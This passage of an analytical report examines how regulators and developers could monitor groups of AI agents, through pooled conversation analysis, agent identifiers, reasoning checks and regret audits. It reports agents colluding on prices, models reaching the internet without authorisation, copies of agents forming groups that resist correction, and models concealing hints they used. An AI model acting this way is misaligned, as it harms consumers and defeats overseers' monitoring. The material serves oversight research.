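A model's developer already holds many of its users' records in one place. Anthropic built Clio to study them without having staff read conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

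1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and short summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Another check by a model removes summaries that still contain private information.
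5. The system arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio's most relevant finding was a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating abuse, and removed them. This is good evidence from a deployed system that pooling conversations can reveal abuse that reviewing them one at a time misses. Using Clio this way reduces privacy, because for safety work Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

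*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a related system that looks for patterns across one user's interactions. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The system summarises each interaction, then has a model read hundreds of these summaries together. Human raters found 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to judge harm. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system had found was a limited amount of advertising spam.

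Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied.

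The pilot excluded business accounts and everyone who connects to Claude through its programming interface. These customers matter most for the lending example, because a lender would normally build an agent through that interface. Tamkin and colleagues' published results also excluded this traffic, although Anthropic ran Clio on some of it for safety investigations. Clio can't show what people did after a conversation, find patterns spread across models from several developers, or prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

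Clio's groups are also not suited to measuring a rate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find problems everywhere. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. An approval ratio needs fixed categories, so Clio is better at suggesting which totals to check than at checking them.

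Searching a pooled record can also be slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for tests in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found four incidents. One had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. A reviewer could recognise each of these serious incidents from a single transcript, but would have to compare many transcripts to find a gap in approval rates.

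Researchers disagree about how well Clio protects users' privacy. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's data and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that the privacy protections of a local copy of Clio failed in their tests, and they don't accept that the Imperial audit settles the question. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that produces similar summaries with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. Clio has no such guarantee because its protection depends on how well its language models follow instructions.

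### Identifiers and logs

A monitor that covers several companies first has to work out which records belong together. Chan and colleagues propose that agents carry identifiers, for example in the header of each request they send to a website. An identifier could point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, and the people and companies behind it. A monitor could then track groups of agents and raise an alarm when some indicator of their joint activity crosses a threshold. To detect collusion, Chan and colleagues suggest using the correlation between price movements as the indicator. Prices also move together when costs change, so such an alarm would justify little more than an investigation.

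Another proposal is to keep activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs. Companies may have to keep these logs long after an agent has stopped running, because its effects can take time to appear. They may also have to combine logs when one agent continues another's work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish instances of the same model. These help an investigator find which copy made a mistake, but the operator and model version are more useful for measuring an approval ratio. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that model developers signal material changes such as fine-tuning. Without that signal, a monitor might pool decisions from before and after an update as if one policy had made them all.

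Little of this infrastructure is ready. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. *AI Identity* (2026), an April review, found no technical standard covering the whole chain of delegation from a person to an agent and on to other agents. In June, China issued its first national standard for giving agents digital IDs (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). In November, the Linux Foundation took on the Agent Name Service, an open scheme that ties an agent's identity to an internet domain (3BL Media, 2026, *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*), though the scheme's published specifications are still drafts.

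Even a finished identity system would only link actions to agents. Someone would still have to record whether each applicant got a loan and which group they belonged to.

### What public data already show

Some monitoring can be done without access to companies' records. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by sending an email or a payment.

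Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over those 16 months. Most supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, and software development accounted for 90% of downloads. But tools for financial transactions were growing quickly, and Stein tracked them as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. One worry is that many agents could withdraw money at the same time and cause something like a bank run.

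Stein measured use by downloads, with counts for about a quarter of the tools. A downloaded tool might never run, or might make a million payments. Tools that companies build privately don't appear in the data. A regulator can therefore use the data to see that agents are gaining the ability to move money, and to decide where to ask for records. The data can't show how much money agents move or whether the total is at risk of exceeding any limit.

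### Why testing single agents isn't enough

Testing each agent carefully before release may not be enough to make a group of agents safe. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that many safety properties don't carry over from agents to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have, and may be able to do things that none of them can do alone. For example, Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that does not.

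The review covers three security incidents. In one, agents justified continuing by pointing out that others were already taking part. In another, harm was spread over several agents' tasks, and monitoring failed to catch it in time. Anderson also warns that when one instance starts to misbehave, others in the same situation are likely to do so too. This is similar to how shared mistakes among copies make independent safety margins unreliable. Anderson therefore recommends monitors built on different models, ideally from a different family.

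The incidents are weaker evidence about how much groups change their members. In the case where agents cited one another, they were probably misbehaving somewhat before they made contact, and the company had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the test. Anderson also reports an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents with the same amount of computation. Still, developers rarely test for group effects. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in the documents companies publish with new models.

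### Giving every harm two responsible parties

Detecting a bad total helps only if someone can still change it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies how to divide decisions so that more than one agent could have prevented each harm. In their definition, an agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have avoided the harm whatever the others did. A system has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

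Mohsen and Naumov's example starts with three factories and three lakes. Each factory has to dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes next to it, and two loads kill the fish in a lake. If all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other two might pick the same lake. When fish die, nobody is responsible in their sense of the word.

In a larger version, six factories act in turn. Each lake has four factories on its shore, two among the first three to act and two among the last three, and its fish die only if all four dump there. Three agents run the factories, and each controls one early factory and one late one. After three loads, there are two possibilities:

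- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can get four loads and the fish are safe.
- One lake has two loads. Different agents control the two remaining factories on its shore, and either agent can save the fish by dumping elsewhere.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, dividing them among k agents is enough. In the factory example, one agent can run the first three factories and another the last three. Either agent can keep the fish alive by sending one load to each lake, so if fish die, both agents could have prevented it. Mohsen and Naumov also give an algorithm that finds such a division, if one exists, in time polynomial in the number of possible situations. That number can be enormous, as it was for a shield covering the lender's whole year.

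The definition requires only that an agent could have prevented the harm, even by absurd means. Suppose two lending agents each handle half of the applicants from each group. Either can guarantee that the four-fifths rule holds by approving everyone in group B and refusing everyone in group A, so the pair has two-oversight. No lender would want that, so a practical definition would have to count only acceptable strategies.

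Making two agents responsible also gives less protection if both run on the same model, because one fault can stop both from intervening. For the 50 companies, a better pair might be the developer, who can change the model, and a regulator who has the pooled record and can order a change.

### Surveillance, secrecy and policing customers

As agents take over people's shopping, banking and correspondence, records of what agents do will also reveal information about the people they act for. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposals. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much agent activity passes through a few companies, and that governments or those companies could abuse this.

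Their reply is to collect data in proportion to the risk and release the least detailed version that serves the purpose. A researcher might get totals, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an outside adjudicator, before seeing names. This approach suits aggregate constraints well because a monitor can usually check a total without knowing who anyone is. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) makes a similar point by asking why anyone wants to identify agents.

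China's system addresses the objection differently. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), it hides the identity of the person behind an agent from every business and lets only a lawful authority uncover it, under due process. This protects people from companies, but people still have to trust the authority.

Pooling data is harder to reconcile with commercial secrecy. Chan and colleagues note that developers increasingly promise business customers confidentiality, sometimes by keeping no logs at all. Monitoring in real time without storing conversations is compatible with some of these promises, but calculating a ratio requires keeping at least running counts. Competitors who can see pooled prices may also find it easier to keep prices high, a danger familiar from the RealPage case. An independent body could hold the figures and release only old or combined ones.

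The last objection is that developers would end up policing their customers. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, and that authorised staff review suspicious cases first. Anthropic has also found through Clio that its other filters were sometimes too strict, such as when they flagged people who wanted help with a CV. These are reasonable safeguards for enforcing a developer's own rules. But in the example with 50 companies, no customer has broken a rule, and the fault may lie in the model, in which case the developer would be investigating itself.

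Outside researchers can reduce this conflict of interest. Anthropic let its pilot partners publish unwelcome findings, though it chose the partners and had the final say on which data they received. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. Each of the 50 companies could report its four counts to an independent body, which would run the test and publish the result. The developer would have to correct any fault in the model, and each company would still be responsible for its own decisions.

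## Can an agent's reasoning about totals be checked?

Pooled counts can show that a model's decisions break a limit, but not whether the model took the limit into account. Language-model agents usually write a chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before they answer or act, which a monitor can read. For an aggregate constraint, there are three separate things to check: whether the agent mentions the total, whether its reasoning about the total changes what it does, and whether the total is correct.

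Whether an agent reasons about a total, whether that reasoning changes its decisions, and whether the total meets its target can have different answers. One instance of a lending model might write that group B's approvals shouldn't fall behind, then refuse a borderline applicant it would have refused anyway. A thousand instances might all adjust their decisions to correct the approval ratio and overshoot, because none has access to the others' approvals. Meta's system moves ad audiences towards a target without any written reasoning.

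### What nine models wrote and what they did

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether a regulator could detect collusion by reading pricing agents' reasoning. They used the standard two-firm market, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Two copies of a model set prices for 300 rounds and reasoned step by step each time. Lee and Park then compared the causes that the agents wrote about with the causes they could find in the data:

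1. A separate language model listed the causal claims in each round's reasoning, for example that a lower price will raise sales. Lee and Park kept any claim that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
2. They looked for causes in the record of prices, sales and profits, mainly by checking whether past values of one variable improve a forecast of another.
3. They compared the two sets of links among four variables: the agent's price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit.

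The faithfulness score is (3J + 2φ + 1)/6. J is the number of links found in both sets divided by the number found in either, and φ is the share of the common links that point the same way. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score about 0.17. (Lee and Park describe a version rescaled to start at zero, but most of their published scores fit this formula.)

They also measured intent. Software labelled each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on its wording. It labelled each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if the two were about equal. Intent divergence is at most 1, and is 0 if the reasoning labels and price labels occur in the same proportions.

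| Model | Faithfulness | Intent divergence | Collusion index, as published | Collusion index, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.678 | 0.096 | 0.978 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 0.937 | 0.232 | 0.561 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.370 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.892 | 0.226 | 0.181 | −0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.856 | 0.333 | −0.298 | −0.69 |
| Four other open models | 0.672 to 0.773 | 0.334 to 0.463 | −2.196 to −0.815 | −2.90 to −1.29 |

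The published index is too high because its benchmark profits leave out how sensitive customers are to price. Lee and Park put the competitive profit at 0.183 per potential customer and the monopoly profit at 0.316, but the market's demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. On their scale, two fully competing sellers would have an index of 0.30.

The main finding still holds after the correction. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning but still priced above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to monopoly profits, and Lee and Park report that it wrote openly about its intent to cooperate, so a regulator could have identified the coordination from its reasoning. With three sellers, where the benchmarks are about right, GPT-5 was again the most faithful, and its index was 0.27, compared with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Faithfulness had no significant correlation with collusion across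 the nine models in the two-firm market, though nine is too few to rule one out.

Lee and Park ran each model only six to ten times in the two-firm market, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The ranking also depends on the cut-off for claims. If a claim has to appear in at least 20% of rounds, GPT-5's score falls to 0.765, slightly below Qwen-2.5 14B's 0.777.

A deeper problem is that a high faithfulness score mostly shows that a model understands the market and reveals less about why it chose its price. Many of the possible links, such as the one from price to sales, follow from how the market works. A low score can also be misleading. In one three-seller run, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. Such an agent might honestly write that it keeps its price high because rivals would retaliate against a cut, but if nobody ever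 cuts, the data contain no retaliation for a statistical test to find.

The intent categories are crude too. Two sellers that both stay at 1.92 count as neutral, although they are colluding perfectly, and a seller that drops from 1.92 to 1.90 may count as competitive. The measure also ignores timing. An agent could write about cooperating in 150 rounds and competing in the other 150, do the opposite in every round, and still have a divergence of zero.

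### Honest reasoning that leaves out the harm

Suppose a pricing agent writes that its rival charges 1.90 and that matching it will protect its margin, and then charges 1.90. The reasoning is honest and explains the action. A monitor that looks for lies or hidden goals will find nothing, because the harm lies in the gap between 1.90 and the competitive price of 1.47, which the agent doesn't know. Lee and Park conclude that overseers have to catch unfaithful reasoning and also recognise faithful reasoning that openly describes anticompetitive behaviour.

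The lender has the same difficulty. An honest explanation of a borderline refusal in group B wouldn't include the approval ratio, so a monitor has to get the ratio from somewhere else.

An agent may also use a total without mentioning it. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used hints inserted by researchers mentioned those hints less than 20% of the time.

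### Planting a sentence in an agent's notes

A researcher can test whether reasoning affects an action by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. Fish and colleagues call this method implantation and used it on their GPT-4 pricing agents, which wrote plans and insights for themselves after every round.

Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 contained "price war" or "pricing war", and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents whose prompt stressed profitability, and that prompt also led to higher prices. The prompt could have caused both the sentences and the prices, so the pattern doesn't show that either caused the other.

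Fish and colleagues then rewound 42 finished runs to just before each round from 2 to 13. Each time, they replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it set its price again with the same market history. Doing this for both agents with three different sentences gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals. They repeated the experiment with four sentences about undercutting the rival.

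| Planted sentence | New prices | Average change | Change under the profitability prompt | Change under the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | 3,024 | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | 4,032 | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The changes were small, about 4% of a monopolist's markup over cost, but went in the direction the sentences suggest. Each kind of sentence also had more effect on agents whose prompts had not already inclined them that way.

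Fish and colleagues point out that they changed several things at once, since the agent lost its old plans and insights as well as gaining a sentence. Losing those notes could explain part of either change. But both experiments erased the same notes, so the loss can't explain the difference of 0.077 between the two kinds of sentence, and the content of the sentence must matter.

The method shows that text in the notes can change a price, but not how much the agents' own sentences changed prices in the original runs. Mentions of price wars were too rare to explain much directly. The effect was weaker under the profitability prompt, and Fish and colleagues infer that agents given this prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though their plans seldom mentioned them. A monitor that searched the plans for "price war" would miss most of that inclination.

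Counting mentions can also mislead in the other direction. When Fish and colleagues told agents with a version of the undercutting prompt to prefer earlier profits, the plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price hardly changed.

### Changing the total the agent is told

A counterfactual probe changes the agent's situation instead of its notes. Lee and Park suggest giving pricing agents hypothetical competitor moves to test whether the agents' stated reasoning holds in situations that never arose in the market. This would help with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, because no rival cut its price and a tester could present a hypothetical cut.

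For an aggregate constraint, the running total is the natural thing to vary. Consider a hypothetical test for the lender, with invented results. The tester runs each of 100 borderline applications from group B several times, using a fresh instance of the agent each time and changing only a line that gives the year's approvals so far. In one version, the agent has approved 150 of 250 applicants from group A and 105 of 250 from group B, so the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.70. In another, it has approved 142 from group B, and the ratio is about 0.95.

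| Agent | Approvals at a ratio of 0.70 | Approvals at a ratio of 0.95 | Share of reasoning that mentions the ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 95% | Uses the ratio and mentions it |
| Y | 36 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 95% | Mentions the ratio without using it |
| Z | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 5% | Uses the ratio without mentioning it |

Someone who read only the reasoning would trust Y as much as X and would worry about Z. The difference between 60 and 35 approvals is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester would also need controls. Changing an irrelevant number, such as the size of the lender's staff, should make no difference, and neither should changing the ratio for applicants who are clearly good or bad risks.

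The lender may not want the agent to respond to a low ratio by approving more applicants, since the law may forbid decisions that depend on an applicant's group. The lender could instead instruct the agent to decide as usual and report when the ratio is low, and the tester would then count those reports.

Even agent X might fail to keep the year's ratio above 0.8 because it reacts too late or too strongly, so the tester should also run it through a simulated year of 1,000 applications with a tally that updates after each decision. Good behaviour in the probe is irrelevant if the deployed instances never receive a tally. Lee and Park add that probes need more computation and may fail if an agent recognises one and adapts its reasoning.

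### Measuring regret instead of reading reasoning

Visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

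An outcome audit avoids this problem because it uses only what the agent did and what happened. For prices, the most developed proposal comes from Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Their audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned per round by replacing each price it used with a better one, given what its rivals charged:

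R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, c is its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ assigns one replacement to each price, so it might change every 1.92 to 1.66 and leave every 1.47 unchanged.

When both sellers in the standard market charge 1.92, either could have earned about 7.5 more per round by charging 1.66, so each has a regret of about 7.5. Two sellers at the competitive price of 1.47 have no regret. The measure leaves out any retaliation that a price cut would provoke, so it can detect sellers that keep prices high for fear of a price war.

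The audit considers each price separately because a weaker test, which compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single price, can miss collusion. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more, so the seller passes the weaker test. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

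The audit can constrain the whole market even though it examines one seller at a time. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. One seller passing the audit doesn't guarantee this, because a rival can manipulate a seller with low regret into charging high prices, though the rival would then fail its own audit.

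### The data a regret audit needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among the possible prices. It doesn't need the seller's code, its reasoning or its rivals' records. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller didn't charge that round. If the seller charges some price 5% of the time, each sale at that price counts 20 times, which makes the estimate correct on average.

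The original audit required a seller to use every possible price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed that requirement by assuming the worst about untested prices. The auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untested price as at the next lower price it tried or, if it tried nothing lower, that every customer would have bought. A seller that never varies its price therefore fails even if the price is competitive, because its data can't rule out a better one. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, which makes the audit suitable for agents that keep prices high because they have stopped experimenting.

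The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the seller uses each at least 1% of the time, the target for regret is 0.05, and the permitted chance of error is 5%. The formula then gives about 6.8 billion rounds, or more than 200 years at one price per second. That amount is certain to be enough, and fewer rounds might be too, but the test adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, so a competitive seller with much less data would fail. The experiments with language-model sellers mostly lasted 300 rounds. Using every price at least 1% of the time could also mean setting a random price in a tenth of all rounds.

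### What passing proves

A pass means the seller's prices were close to its best responses for at least one cost the auditor considers plausible. Hartline and colleagues call this plausible non-collusion. The auditor usually doesn't know the true cost, so it calculates regret for every cost in a range and uses the lowest.

In a simulation from the 2025 paper, two Q-learning sellers usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the best competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but would have been only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, and ignoring the margin of error, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor considers 0.30 plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating costs in each market or requiring algorithms to log the cost they are given.

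Failing the test doesn't prove collusion either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that sellers can fail because their algorithms make statistical mistakes or because they learn collusive strategies. Hartline and colleagues consider it reasonable to prohibit both, because good algorithms that can pass already exist.

The result also covers only one run of the algorithm. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm passes if it happens to run the competitive one. This is acceptable for a limit on what actually happened, but a regulator can't treat the pass as permission for the next year.

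An audit of only one agent's record can miss dependence between agents, including between copies of one model. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for bidders in auctions.
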